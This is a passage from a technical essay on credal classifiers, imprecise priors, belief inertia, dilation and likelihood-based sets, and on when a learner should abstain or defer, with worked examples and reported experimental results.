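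An accuracy of 22% on the letters data set is poor, but far better than the 4% that random guessing would achieve. The 31% on Spambase is uncertain because it comes from very few cases and varied a lot between runs. Coverage was low on Glass because it had only about 100 training cases for six classes, so the imaginary cases had more influence.

A simpler way to find doubtful cases is to pick those where naive Bayes gives its answer a low probability. These overlap with the cases where the credal classifier returns both classes, but the two sets can differ. On Spect, with only 67 training cases, the credal classifier returned both classes whenever naive Bayes gave its answer a probability below 75%, and on these cases naive Bayes did no better than guessing. On Spambase, with about 1,300 training cases, the credal classifier returned a single class for about 40% of the cases where naive Bayes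 gave its answer a probability of only 50–55%.

Dependence on the prior is more worrying when naive Bayes gives its answer a high probability. Across all 18 data sets, that probability was above 90% in 62% of cases. The credal classifier marked 1.5% of these high-probability cases as prior-dependent. Naive Bayes was right on only 54% of the marked cases, compared with 94% of the rest. The width of the credal interval varies with how much information the training data contain about similar cases. Corani and Zaffalon note that if the width were constant, a stricter threshold on naive Bayes would have the same effect as the credal classifier.

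The classifier can also take a worst case over missing data. If nobody knows why a value is missing, it may be unsafe to assume that its absence is uninformative, so the classifier considers every way of filling it in. This makes it defer much more often. In the same experiment, coverage fell from 91.1% to 33.0%, and naive Bayes was still right on 74.2% of the cases that the credal classifier no longer covered. On the Splice data set, coverage was practically zero, although naive Bayes was right 94.5% of the time.

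Unseen feature values make this worse. In a data set about eucalyptus trees, 35 test cases lacked a value for the trees' vigour, and every class had at least one level of vigour that had never occurred with it. The classifier therefore returned all five classes for all 35 cases, even though it classified them accurately when it ignored the missing value. After Corani and Zaffalon ruled out two of the seven possible levels, it returned only the right class in 32 cases.

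Such caution can help when the missing data are misleading. Corani and Zaffalon used a data set for predicting the party of members of the US Congress from three votes, and hid votes in different patterns in the training and test data. Naive Bayes had an estimated accuracy of 88.2% in cross-validation on the training data, but its accuracy on the test data was 71.4%. The cautious classifier classified 55.3% of the test cases and was right on 99.2% of those. Naive Bayes was right on 37.1% of the rest. The example was deliberately adversarial, and it is unclear how often real data behave like this.

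### A set of priors over models

The naive credal classifier varies the prior over frequencies but always assumes that features are independent within each class. If that assumption is wrong, it affects the predictions under every prior in the set. AODE (averaged one-dependence estimators), a relative of naive Bayes, relaxes the assumption. It builds one model for each feature and averages the models' predictions. In each model, all the other features may depend on that feature as well as on the class.

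Corani and Antonucci (2012), in *Credal Classification based on AODE and compression coefficients*, developed two credal versions. The first weights each model by its prior probability times the probability it gave to the correct classes in the training data. A single-prior version would give all the models equal prior weight, while the credal version allows any prior that gives each model at least 0.01. With ten models, each model's prior weight can therefore range from 0.01 to 0.91. The classifier again compares the classes in pairs and can solve each comparison exactly by linear programming.

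For ten models, this is the same as an ε-contamination set around the uniform prior with ε = 0.9. In the previous section, a contamination of 5% was enough to make a learner with deterministic hypotheses defer most of the time. Here the classifier still gave a single class in 94% of cases, averaged over 40 data sets. The models are probabilistic, so the data can favour one over another by a large factor, and models that fit about equally well often agree on the class. Corani and Antonucci also drop any model whose likelihood is less than one ten-thousandth of the best model's, which leaves a plausible set in the sense of the first section.

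The single-prior version was right on 83% of the covered cases and 52% of the prior-dependent ones. On the prior-dependent cases, the credal version returned 2.3 classes on average and included the right one 90% of the time.

The second version replaces the Bayesian weights with *compression weights*, which depend on logarithms. If L_j is the probability that model j gave to the training classes and P_j is its prior weight, its compression weight before rescaling is

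1 − (ln L_j + ln P_j) / (ln L_0 + ln P_0)

where L_0 and P_0 belong to a model that ignores all the features and has a fixed prior weight of 0.01. Suppose there are 1,000 training cases in two equally common classes, so that ln L_0 is about −693, and that ln L_j is −300. Raising P_j from 0.01 to 0.90 multiplies the model's Bayesian weight by 90 before rescaling, but raises its compression weight only from 0.563 to 0.570.

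Coverage with these weights was 99%, and on 18 of the 40 data sets the classifier never returned more than one class. The single-prior version was right on 82% of the covered cases and 47% of the others, and it gave slightly better probabilities than ordinary AODE. Prior dependence thus almost disappeared with very little deferral, but this required giving up Bayes' rule for weighting the models. The set also includes only priors over models. The frequencies inside each model still come from a single Dirichlet prior, so an answer that holds under every prior in the set might change under a different prior over frequencies. Corani and Antonucci point out that one credal classifier can label a case prior-dependent while another labels it safe.

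### Abstaining because the case is ambiguous

A credal classifier abstains when its answer depends on the prior, so it may still answer when a mistake is likely. With s = 2 and counts of 520 and 480, the probability of the first class lies between 0.519 and 0.521. That class is more probable under every prior in the set, so the classifier returns it alone. If the counts reflect the true frequencies, it will be wrong about 48% of the time. In the running example, where a right answer is worth +1 and a wrong one −9, the expected payoff is about −3.8.

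An ordinary classifier with a *reject option*, which follows the posterior rule, would abstain here. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right answer and d for abstaining, with d < 1/2, the classifier answers only when the posterior probability of the best class is at least 1 − d. In the running example, d is 0.1. More data make prior-dependent cases rarer, so on a very large data set a credal classifier gives a single answer in almost every case, but a classifier with a reject option still abstains on cases that are ambiguous even when the probabilities are well known.

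Corani and Antonucci propose that a classifier for two-class problems abstain if its answer depends on the prior or if the *lower* probability of the best class is below 1 − d. The second condition includes the first, because 1 − d is more than 1/2, and a class whose probability exceeds 1/2 under every prior wins under every prior. The proposal is therefore the worst-case rule from the first section, applied to the choice between answering and abstaining.

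The extra deferral is easy to calculate when the only data are class counts. Let s = 2 and d = 0.1, and suppose every case has belonged to the same class. A classifier that splits the two imaginary cases evenly between the classes reaches a probability of 0.9 after 8 cases. The worst-case rule uses the lower probability, which reaches 0.9 after 18. If 95% of cases belong to the most common class, the two numbers are about 16 and 36. The worst-case rule needs 2.25 times as much data whenever that class's frequency is above 90%. At lower frequencies, both classifiers eventually abstain on every case.

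Corani and Antonucci left the experimental comparison to future research and noted that lower posterior probabilities can be hard to compute. Other researchers have since worked on reject options for credal classifiers. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) cites a 2018 paper by Nguyen and colleagues on rejection in risk-averse decisions.

### Scoring an answer with several classes

Comparing a credal classifier with an ordinary one requires a score for answers such as "flu or a cold". *Discounted accuracy* gives an answer 1/k if it lists k classes and one of them is right, and 0 if none is. Zaffalon, Corani and Mauá (2011), in *Utility-Based Accuracy Measures to Empirically Evaluate Credal Classifiers*, derive this score from a betting game in which the house accepts bets only on single classes and pays 1 for each correct bet. A bettor who can't choose between k classes can pick one at random.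 If the right class is on the list, this wins with probability 1/k however likely each class is, and no other strategy guarantees a higher probability.

On this score, an ordinary classifier beats a credal classifier if it does better than random guessing within the sets that the credal classifier returns. Zaffalon and colleagues therefore expect the credal classifier almost never to win. In their experiments with artificial two-class data, naive Bayes scored higher. With 25 training cases, about 20% of the test cases were prior-dependent, and naive Bayes classified 64% of those correctly. With 100 training cases, the figures were 4% and 54%.

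The 2008 results are less one-sided. On four of the eight two-class data sets, including Spect and Spambase, naive Bayes was right on fewer than half of the prior-dependent cases, which would put the credal classifier slightly ahead even on discounted accuracy. But these averages are based on few cases.

Zaffalon and colleagues also think that discounted accuracy undervalues admitting ignorance. If one doctor always says "healthy or diseased" and another picks a diagnosis by tossing a coin, both have an expected score of 1/2, but only the first doctor's score is certain. Someone who dislikes risk would prefer the first doctor, so Zaffalon and colleagues apply a risk-averse utility function to the score. In most of their experiments, a two-class answer that included the true class was worth 0.65 instead of 0.5.

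With two classes, the credal classifier scores higher if this value exceeds the ordinary classifier's accuracy on the prior-dependent cases. At 0.65, it scored slightly higher on both the artificial data and a data set of chess endgames, where naive Bayes was right on 59–65% of the prior-dependent cases. At 0.6, naive Bayes was slightly ahead on the chess data, so the outcome depends on a value the evaluator has to choose. Zaffalon, Corani and Mauá (2012), in *Evaluating credal classifiers by utility-discounted predictive accuracy*, developed the measure further and used it to test more classifiers.

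The argument from risk is also weaker when many decisions count together. A patient cares about a single diagnosis, but a trader who makes hundreds of trades a day cares mostly about the total, where good and bad luck tend to cancel out. For the utility functions that Zaffalon and colleagues examine, the advantage of the doctor who always names both options over the one who tosses a coin eventually shrinks towards zero as the number of decisions grows.

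Corani and Antonucci scored a correct two-class answer at either 0.65 or 0.8. Their first credal classifier improved on its single-prior version by about 1% with the lower score and 2% with the higher, and the one with compression weights generally improved by less than 1%. The gains are small because the credal versions change only prior-dependent answers, which make up 6% of the total for the first classifier and 1% for the second. The comparisons favour the credal classifiers because the ordinary ones have to answer every time. Scoring a two-class answer at 0.65 is equivalent to offering a reject option with a loss of 0.35, which an ordinary classifier could also have used by abstaining whenever its posterior was below 0.65. Some of the measured benefit may therefore come from being allowed to abstain rather than from using a set of priors to decide when.

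### Later work

These experiments are old and used small data sets. The 40 in the 2012 study ranged from 57 to 12,960 cases. On such data, newer credal classifiers soon outperformed the original naive credal classifier. The version of AODE with compression weights scored significantly higher than the original at both values assigned to a two-class answer, but its advantage over credal decision trees and credal averaging of naive Bayes models was not significant at the 95% level.

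Researchers still use the original classifier as a component. *Skeptical binary inferences in multi-label problems with sets of probabilities* (2022) applies it to each label separately in problems where a case can have several labels. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) describes an extension to sum-product networks, a more flexible kind of probabilistic model. Researchers have also developed credal random forests and neural networks that predict credal sets.

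Later work on scoring has not produced a single agreed measure. In *Set-valued classification*, Chzhen, Denis and colleagues (2021) survey methods that return several classes and describe most of them as different compromises between error rate and set size. They conclude that no formulation is uniformly better. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Epistemic Predictions* lets users set the balance between accuracy and precision for their own application.

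## Sets of priors that stay wide however much data arrives

The naive credal classifier covers most cases because its intervals narrow as data arrive. With s = 2 in the imprecise Dirichlet model, the learner in the running example can act after 18 safe cases in a row. But this assumes that the learner knew for certain whether each case was safe. If it relies on a sensor that errs in either direction, even once in a million readings, the lower probability of safety stays at zero however many readings it takes.

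### Near-ignorance and imperfect observations

An interval is *vacuous* if it contains every possible value, which for a probability means 0 to 1. Walley showed that a learner with vacuous beliefs about everything keeps them whatever it observes. He suggested starting from *near-ignorance* instead, with a large set of priors that is vacuous about some quantities but not others. The imprecise Dirichlet model is an example, and it can learn because it fixes the strength of the prior.

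Near-ignorance is attractive because it satisfies two principles that Walley considered necessary for ignorance. The symmetry principle is that an ignorant learner shouldn't favour any category over another. The embedding principle is that the probability of an event shouldn't depend on how finely the alternatives are divided. Equal probabilities violate the embedding principle, because splitting "unsafe" into two kinds of accident reduces the probability of "safe" from 1/2 to 1/3. Walley proved that only vacuous probabilities for the categories satisfy both principles.

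Piatti, Zaffalon and colleagues (2009), in *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance*, consider a learner that never sees a case's true category, only a reading that depends on it with known error probabilities. Let θ stand for the unknown shares of the categories, f(θ) for the quantity of interest, and L(θ) for the probability of the observed readings given θ. Suppose that

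- f is continuous and the set of priors is vacuous about it, so that its prior expectation can be anywhere between its minimum and its maximum, and
- L is continuous and greater than zero for every θ.

Then the set is still vacuous about f after the readings. (It is enough for L to be positive where f reaches its minimum and maximum, and continuous nearby.)

The reason is that a vacuous set contains a sequence of priors under which the expected value of f approaches its maximum. Since f can't exceed its maximum, these priors must put nearly all their weight close to the points that attain it. Near those points, a given set of readings has at least some small positive probability c. Other values of θ may make the readings far more likely, but their likelihood is bounded and their prior weight shrinks to zero along the sequence. Their posterior weight therefore shrinks to zero too, and the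 posterior expectation of f approaches the maximum. The same argument works for the minimum. More readings may make c smaller, so the learner may have to go further along the sequence, but the set always contains a prior that brings the posterior expectation equally close to the maximum.

Suppose a sensor reports "safe" or "unsafe" and is wrong 1% of the time, whether or not the case is safe. If θ is the share of safe cases, the probability of a "safe" reading is 0.99θ + 0.01(1 − θ), which is at least 0.01. After 18 "safe" readings, the hypothesis that no case is safe (θ = 0) still has a likelihood of 0.01^18, or 10^−36. The table shows the probability that the next case is safe after these readings, for s = 2 and different prior fractions t of safe cases.

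| Prior fraction of safe cases (t) | Perfect sensor | Sensor with 1% errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 10^−36 | 0.90 | 0.004 |
| Limit as t approaches 0 | 0.90 | 0 |

A learner that takes the worst case over all values of t defers permanently, even though a Bayesian who uses t = 0.5 can safely ignore the sensor's errors. Making the sensor more accurate doesn't help unless some of its readings become infallible. Measurements with normally distributed noise cause the same problem, because any category could have produced any value.

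For the imprecise Dirichlet model, Piatti and colleagues show that the lower probability of a category rises above zero only after a reading that no other category could have produced. Whether the learner ever acts therefore depends on which kind of error its alarm makes. If the alarm always sounds for an unsafe case but sometimes sounds for a safe one, silence proves that a case is safe, and 18 silent cases in a row again give a lower probability of 0.9. If it never sounds for a safe case but occasionally misses an unsafe one, a silent case could be either, so the lower probability of safety stays at zero and the learner never acts.

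The learner can also predict the sensor's readings instead of the true categories. The probability of a "safe" reading must lie between 0.01 and 0.99. If the learner takes these limits into account, its interval for the next reading stays at exactly 0.01 to 0.99. If it ignores them and later converts its predictions back into probabilities of safety, it can get impossible results. After 18 "safe" readings, for example, the upper probability of another is 1, which converts to a probability of safety of (1 − 0.01)/0.98, or about 1.01.

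The remaining option is to assume the readings are always right. People who apply the imprecise Dirichlet model usually do this, and the classifiers in the previous section also treated every recorded class as correct. Piatti and colleagues think this is hard to justify in theory but acknowledge that it has produced useful results. They leave this contradiction as an open problem.

### Is it reasonable never to learn?

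Philosophers call this failure to learn *belief inertia*. Rinard (2013), in *Against Radical Credal Imprecision*, gives an example in which either all the marbles in an urn are green or exactly a tenth of them are. The set of priors gives "all green" every probability from 0 to 1. Each green marble drawn, with replacement, multiplies the odds of "all green" by 10 under every prior except those that give it probability 0 or 1. But for any posterior probability there is a prior that leads to it, so the interval still runs from 0 to 1 after four billion green marbles. Rinard thinks anyone who has seen this evidence should at least consider "all green" more likely than not.

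The philosopher James M. Joyce accepts inertia in a similar case, a coin of completely unknown bias. Vallinder's *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* quotes him as writing, "You cannot learn anything in cases of pronounced ignorance". Joyce argues that learning requires prior views about how data should change one's beliefs, and that someone who is truly ignorant has no definite views of this kind. On this account, the learner with the noisy sensor is right to keep deferring, because its initial beliefs don't determine how much weight to give the readings.

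Vallinder argues that Joyce can't limit the problem to a few unusual coins. Joyce wants the set to contain every probability function compatible with the evidence. Before there is any evidence, some of these functions give a claim a probability near 0 and others near 1, unless logic alone settles the claim. Knowing the objective chance of an event would narrow the interval, but the learner would first have to find out the chance, usually by using physical theories about which it is just as ignorant. Vallinder concludes that the interval stays as wide as possible unless the evidence logically entails the claim or its negation. A learner that defers when its interval is wide would then in effect be applying the unanimity rule to every hypothesis that logic allows.

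This is a good objection to including every prior that the evidence permits but, as Vallinder accepts, not to credal sets in general. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, argues that inertia doesn't affect a large class of imprecise beliefs. Moss (2020), in *Global Constraints on Imprecise Credences*, proposes solving the problem with constraints on the set as a whole. Xu (2025), in *Belief inertia and awareness-evidence commutativity*, argues that inertia can also make beliefs depend on whether someone thought of a new possibility before or after getting the evidence.

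### When an observation widens the interval

Dilation can make a learner defer even if it started with a precise probability. The earlier example of dilation involved two coin flips whose dependence was unknown, but the events can also be independent. Let X be the toss of a fair coin, and let Y be an independent event whose probability p could be anything from 0 to 1. Someone who has seen both tells the learner only whether they match, meaning that the coin landed heads and Y happened, or it landed tails and Y didn't. Then

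P(match) = ½p + ½(1 − p) = ½

P(heads | match) = ½p / ½ = p

If they don't match, the probability of heads is 1 − p. The learner was sure that the probability of heads was one half, but after either message it can only say that the probability is between 0 and 1.

Suppose an action yields 3 if the coin landed heads and −1 if it landed tails, and deferring yields 0. Before the message, acting has an expected payoff of +1 under every prior in the set, so the learner acts. After either message, the lower expectation of acting is −1, so the learner defers. The learner can foresee this, and under the worst-case rule it would give up almost 1 unit of payoff to avoid hearing the message. By contrast, under the unanimity rule with deterministic hypotheses, more data can turn deferral into action but never action into deferral.

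Wasserman and Seidenfeld point out that dilation conflicts with the Bayesian result that free information is always worth having before a decision, but they disagree about how serious this is. Wasserman finds it unacceptable that a learner could endorse an action now while knowing that it will reject the action whatever it learns. In the coin example, the plan of acting after either message still has an expected payoff of +1 under every prior. The learner loses this payoff only because it recalculates the worst case after the message. The infra-Bayesian update, covered later, is designed to avoid this problem.

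The statistician Constantinos Goutis, commenting on Wasserman and Seidenfeld's paper, defended dilation by arguing that it reveals uncertainty that was already there. The learner knew the probability of heads but not the probability of heads *and* a match, which is p/2. Pedersen and Wheeler, in *Demystifying Dilation*, similarly argue that the most striking examples rest on faulty reasoning or badly constructed models. They note that dilation can't occur if the event of interest is known to be independent of what the learner will observe. In the coin example, X is independent of Y, but it is independent of the match only if p is one half. The two are easy to confuse, which makes the result look stranger than it is.

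This defence convincingly explains why the interval widens, but the learner still ends up deferring. It does suggest where to expect dilation, which requires a set of priors that leaves open whether the observation counts for or against the event. If the learner knew that p was between 0.8 and 0.9, a match would raise the probability of heads to the same range and a mismatch would lower it to between 0.1 and 0.2, so either message would be useful.

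It's unclear how often dilation matters in practice. Dilation requires every possible observation to widen the interval, and Wasserman and Seidenfeld show that ordinary noisy data often fail this condition because some observations clearly favour the hypothesis. However, they also show that a learner who can flip independent fair coins can use any event without a precise probability to construct another event that dilates. *Divisive conditioning* (1997) finds that dilation persists in large samples under some robust Bayesian models.

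### Excluding extreme priors in advance

Piatti and colleagues attribute the failure to learn mainly to priors that are arbitrarily close to certainty. In their preliminary experiments, learning became possible once they excluded these priors by setting a minimum distance from certainty, which can be as small as one likes.

In Rinard's urn, the learner doesn't have to defer for long if we exclude priors that put the probability of "all green" arbitrarily close to zero. Suppose acting is safe only if the marbles are all green, so the learner needs odds of 9 to 1 on "all green" before it acts. If every prior gives "all green" a probability of at least one in a thousand, four green marbles are enough. With a minimum of one in a million, the learner needs seven, and with one in a billion, ten.

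But the learner no longer counts as ignorant, and someone has to choose the minimum. Rinard gives a reason to exclude at least some extreme priors. A person should be more confident of drawing a green marble from an urn with a million marbles, all but one of them green, than from an urn with unknown contents. So no reasonable prior can give green a probability of 0.999999 or more for the unknown urn. But she thinks any exact endpoint would be arbitrary, much like an exact shade at which red stops being red.

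Excluding priors that are nearly certain at the start is also not enough. Joyce suggested, without endorsing it, that the initial probability of heads for the coin of unknown bias could be restricted to an interval such as 0.1 to 0.9. Vallinder proves that the posterior interval would always contain the initial interval, because the set still includes arbitrarily strong priors. Suppose the coin lands heads 900 times in 1,000. A prior worth 10,000 imaginary tosses, 1,300 of them heads, starts at 0.13 and rises only to 2,200/11,000, or 0.2.

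Vallinder suggests that the learner could learn if it used only beta priors, which act like α imaginary heads and β imaginary tails, and kept the ratio of α to β between 1/m and m. This doesn't work, because limiting the ratio limits only the initial probability, and the set also needs a limit on α + β. For m = 9, the condition still allows a prior with 1,300 imaginary heads and 8,700 imaginary tails. With at most 100 imaginary tosses and an initial probability between 0.1 and 0.9, the interval after 900 heads in 1,000 tosses runs from about 0.83 to 0.90. The imprecise Dirichlet model also limits α + β but doesn't limit the initial probability, so it works with perfect observations and fails with noisy ones.

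### Discarding priors that predicted badly

The learner can use the data to discard priors instead of excluding them in advance. *Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1993) sets out a maximum-likelihood rule, which keeps only the priors that gave the observed event the highest probability and then updates those by Bayes' rule.

This ends inertia, but it can make the learner too confident. In Rinard's urn, a prior that gives "all green" a probability of q gives drawing a green marble a probability of q + 0.1(1 − q). This is highest at q = 1, so after one green marble the rule discards every other prior, and the learner goes from complete ignorance to certainty that all the marbles are green. A Bayesian who started at one half would be at 0.91. If the next marble is red, Bayes' rule can't be applied, because the learner's only remaining prior gave this a probability of zero.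 If the learner had instead gone back to its original set and judged each prior on both marbles together, it would have correctly concluded that only a tenth are green.

The rule doesn't prevent dilation in the coin example. Every prior gives a match a probability of one half, whatever p is, so the learner discards none of them. The rule would make a difference if the set also allowed Y to depend on X. After a match, the learner would keep only the priors under which X and Y always match, and after a mismatch only those under which they never do. The probability of heads would stay at one half either way, but only because the learner had drawn an unwarranted conclusion about how X and Y are related. Gong and Meng's *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) stresses that the same set of priors can dilate under one updating rule and not under another.

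Less drastic rules keep more of the set. The rule in Cheng (2019), *Relative Maximum Likelihood Updating of Ambiguous Beliefs*, shrinks the set part of the way towards the priors with the highest likelihood, and shrinks it further the more willing the learner is to discard priors. Vallinder discusses a rule that discards any prior under which the evidence had a probability below a fixed threshold. He objects that the result can depend on the order of the evidence and that the set can end up empty. With a threshold of 1%, a learner that received seven coin tosses as one piece of evidence would discard even a prior that assigned probability 1 to the coin being fair, because every sequence has a probability of 1/128 under that prior.

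A *relative* threshold compares each prior with the best one, so the set never becomes empty. Suppose the learner in Rinard's urn example keeps every prior whose likelihood for the data so far is at least a tenth of the highest. After one green marble, it still has the whole set. After two, it has discarded every prior that gave "all green" a probability below about 0.09. The lower posterior probability of "all green" is then 0.91, so the learner can act. With a threshold of a hundredth, it needs three green marbles.

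The drawback is that the learner sometimes discards a prior it would have kept under Bayes' rule. Someone who initially gave "all green" a probability of one in a thousand would raise it to only about 0.09 after two green marbles and would want the learner to defer. The learner acts anyway, because it has discarded that person's prior. If only a tenth of the marbles are green, it will see two green marbles in a row 1% of the time and act when it shouldn't. The stricter threshold reduces this to 0.1%.

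## Sets defined by how well a model fits the data

The relative threshold at the end of the previous section discarded priors that predicted the data much worse than the best one. A learner can apply the same idea directly to hypotheses, without a prior. It keeps every hypothesis that fits the data nearly as well as the best one, instead of every hypothesis consistent with the data. The set can then shrink even when the data are noisy, and it still makes sense when no hypothesis in the class is true.

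### Abstaining where almost-best classifiers disagree

Bousquet and Zhivotovskiy (2019), in *Fast classification rates without standard margin assumptions*, use such a set to learn without assuming realizability. They consider a class F of classifiers that choose between two labels, and F need not contain the best possible classifier. Their results depend on the VC dimension d of F, which is the size of the largest set of cases that members of F can label in every possible way.

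Let ĝ be the classifier in F that makes the fewest errors on n examples. Another classifier f is *almost best* if

error rate of f − error rate of ĝ ≤ c(r² + r√ρ), where r = √((d ln(n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n)

Here both error rates are measured on the n examples, ρ is the share of them on which f and ĝ disagree, δ is the probability that the guarantee fails, and c is a fixed constant. The threshold depends on ρ because the error rates of two classifiers that rarely disagree can't differ much by chance, so even a small difference is informative. With n = 10,000, d = 10, δ = 0.05 and c = 1, a classifier that disagrees with ĝ on a quarter of the examples can have an error rate up to 5 percentage points higher than ĝ's and still count as almost best.

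The algorithm pairs ĝ with each almost-best classifier in turn, including ĝ itself. Each pair answers where its two members agree and abstains where they differ. Using n fresh examples, the algorithm picks the pair with the lowest average loss, where an error costs 1 and an abstention costs ½ − p. At p = 0, abstaining costs as much as guessing at random. With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen pair's expected loss exceeds the error rate of the best classifier in F by at most a constant times

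(d ln(n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / (np)

This excess falls roughly as 1/n for any fixed p above zero, even 0.01. If F need not contain the best possible classifier, an algorithm that always answers can't in general guarantee better than 1/√n, even with noise-free labels. To cut its excess to a tenth, that algorithm needs 100 times as much data, while the abstaining algorithm needs a little over 10 times as much.

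The algorithm abstains much less than the unanimity rule because only one pair has to agree. In the first section's example of lines in the plane, unanimity gave zero coverage, but any two of the surviving lines disagree on very few points. If the labels are noise-free and the true line is in the class, the share of cases on which the algorithm abstains falls roughly as 1/n. But it may be wrong on cases where its two classifiers agree.

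The guarantee is weak when mistakes carry a large loss, because it compares the learner with a classifier that always answers. The algorithm can match that classifier and still do worse than a learner that always defers. In the running example, a mistake has a loss of 1 and deferring has a loss of 0.1. If the best classifier in F is wrong 20% of the time, its average loss is 0.2, while always deferring would give a loss of only 0.1.

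### Relative likelihood

When hypotheses assign probabilities to data, the likelihood is a natural measure of fit. The *relative likelihood* of a hypothesis is the probability it assigns to the observed data, divided by the highest probability that any hypothesis in the class assigns to them. The learner keeps every hypothesis whose relative likelihood is at least a threshold α. At α = 1, only the best-fitting hypotheses remain, and lowering α widens the set.

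Suppose the learner in the running example is estimating θ, the share of cases that are safe. After N safe cases in a row, the relative likelihood of θ is θ^N, so the lowest θ in the set is α^(1/N). With α = 0.16, this lower bound reaches 0.9 after 18 cases, the same number as in the imprecise Dirichlet model with s = 2. With α = 0.01, it takes 44 cases.

This method also works with an imperfect sensor, whereas the near-ignorant learner in the previous section could never act on such a sensor's readings. If the sensor is wrong 1% of the time, the hypothesis that no case is safe has a relative likelihood of about 10^−36 after 18 "safe" readings. The learner drops that hypothesis and, with α = 0.16, can still act after those 18 readings.

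The learner still has to choose α, but for simple models α corresponds to a confidence level. With one unknown parameter and plenty of data, α = 0.15 gives approximately a 95% confidence interval, which excludes the true value about one time in 20.

### Approximating the set with neural networks

Nobody can list every neural network that fits a large data set nearly as well as the best one, so *Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood* (Löhr, Mohr and colleagues, 2025) approximates the set with an ensemble of 20 networks. The method gives the networks target relative likelihoods spread between α and 1, and stops training each one when it reaches its target. To make the networks differ, it adds a large constant to one class's output in each network at the start, so that different networks begin by giving different classes a probability near 1. For a new case, each class gets an interval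 from the lowest to the highest probability that any network gives it. The credal set contains every distribution within these intervals.

A *credal wrapper* forms the same kind of intervals from an ordinary ensemble. It has no threshold, but adding a network to the ensemble can widen the intervals and never narrow them. *Credal deep ensembles* use networks that output a lower and an upper probability for each class. Training uses all the examples for the upper probabilities and only the hardest for the lower ones, so the share of examples that counts as hard affects the width of the intervals.

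Both methods have done better than plain ensembles in some tests. *Credal Wrapper of Model Averaging for Uncertainty Estimation in Classification* (2024) reports that the wrapper's probabilities matched actual frequencies more closely on corrupted images. *Epistemic Deep Learning* reports that credal deep ensembles were also better calibrated and were better at detecting unfamiliar images.

To compare the methods, Löhr and colleagues used data in which many people had labelled each item, and treated the share of people who chose each label as the true distribution. The data included CIFAR-10, which has small images in ten classes, and ChaosNLI, which has sentence pairs with three possible relations. The table shows how often the credal set contained the human distribution and how wide its intervals were on average.

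| Method | CIFAR-10: contains human distribution | CIFAR-10: width | ChaosNLI: contains human distribution | ChaosNLI: width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative likelihood, α = 0.2 | 75% | 0.23 | 85% | 0.69 |
| Relative likelihood, α = 0.8 | 58% | 0.11 | 41% | 0.37 |
| Relative likelihood, α = 1 | 50% | 0.05 | 25% | 0.24 |
| Credal wrapper | 45% | 0.04 | 45% | 0.39 |
| Credal deep ensemble | 9% | 0.001 | 0.1% | 0.02 |
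| Ordinary ensemble, convex hull | 0% | 0.04 | 30% | 0.39 |
| Bayesian networks with different priors, convex hull | 33% | 0.13 | 20% | 0.35 |

The credal deep ensembles came close to giving single probabilities. Löhr and colleagues attribute this to a loss function that pulls the lower and upper probabilities together. They reimplemented all the rival methods, but had only a general description of the Bayesian one.

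The wrapper and the convex hull of an ordinary ensemble have the same width, but on CIFAR-10 the wrapper contained the human distribution 45% of the time and the hull never did. A learner that acts when one particular class is probable enough would still act in exactly the same cases with either set, because the lowest probability of that class in both sets is the lowest that any network gave it. How often a set contains the true distribution is therefore a poor guide to how well a learner would defer.

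Lowering α makes the sets contain the human distribution more often, but largely by widening them for all images. At α = 1, a picture of a house number received a higher uncertainty score than a CIFAR-10 image about 95% of the time. At α = 0.2, this fell to 58%, close to the 50% expected by chance. A learner that used the wider sets would defer on many familiar images too.

The threshold also seems to lose its statistical meaning here. At α = 0.2, the weakest network classified only 49% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with about 94% for the reference network. A network that poor can't reach a fifth of the reference network's likelihood over all 50,000 training images, so the ratio presumably applies to an average image. Over the whole data set, the weakest network's relative likelihood would be far too small for any ordinary confidence region to include it.

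Löhr and colleagues did not measure accuracy on the cases where a learner would act, or compare their method with a plain ensemble average. *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty* (2026) does study selective prediction with relative-likelihood sets from image classifiers, but its purpose is to evaluate measures of uncertainty.

An ensemble's average can hide disagreement among its networks. The average probability of "safe" is 0.96 if all 20 networks give 0.96, but also if 19 give 0.99 and one gives 0.39. A learner that uses the average acts in both cases, while one that uses the wrapper defers in the second. But the first learner could also defer more often by raising its cutoff. The wrapper is better only if it makes fewer mistakes at the same coverage, and none of these results shows whether it does.

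### Intervals from a single network

Training 20 copies of a very large model is rarely practical. Hofman, Löhr and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration*, instead start from one trained network and add a constant t to its score for a class. They find the lowest and highest values of t that keep the relative likelihood on the training data at or above α, and use them to calculate the interval for every new case. For CLIP, a model that matches images with text, they lacked the original training data, so they measured the likelihood on training images from the new task.

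On CIFAR-10, the method's sets were narrower than the wrapper's and contained the human distribution more often. Ensembles were slightly better at detecting unfamiliar images but needed far more training.

Hofman and colleagues describe the likelihood approach as "prior-free", but their intervals add little to the original network's judgement. Adding t to a class's score multiplies its odds by e^t, and the limits on t are the same for every new case. Dividing the network's odds by a fixed factor k therefore gives the lower probability of "safe", just as in the density-ratio class, and the learner acts when the network's original odds are at least 9k to 1. For a given class, this gives the same decisions as the single network with a stricter cutoff, so the learner can defer on a case where the network is confidently wrong only if it also defers on every case where the network is less confident.

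### Calibrating the set on held-out cases

Conformal methods base the size of a set on how far a model's past predictions were from the truth. *Conformalized Credal Set Predictors* (2024) applies this to credal sets. Suppose a model predicts label distributions for 99 held-out cases with known true distributions, which gives 99 distances between prediction and truth. For a new case, the credal set contains every distribution no further from the prediction than the 90th smallest of these distances. If the new case and the held-out cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, the set contains the true distribution with probability at least 90%.

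This guarantee needs no prior and doesn't require a good model, since a bad model produces larger sets. But it requires calibration cases with known label distributions, which are expensive if each case needs dozens of human labels. It also holds only on average over cases, so the sets can fail much more than 10% of the time on some recognisable group if they fail less often elsewhere.

### When all the networks share a mistake

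In the tank example from the first section, suppose that 20 networks all learn to sort photographs by brightness, perhaps because brightness is easier to learn than shape. Given a sunny photograph of an American tank, each network assigns a probability of at least 0.99 that the tank is Soviet. The interval is narrow and the lower probability is at least 0.99, so the learner acts on the wrong answer.

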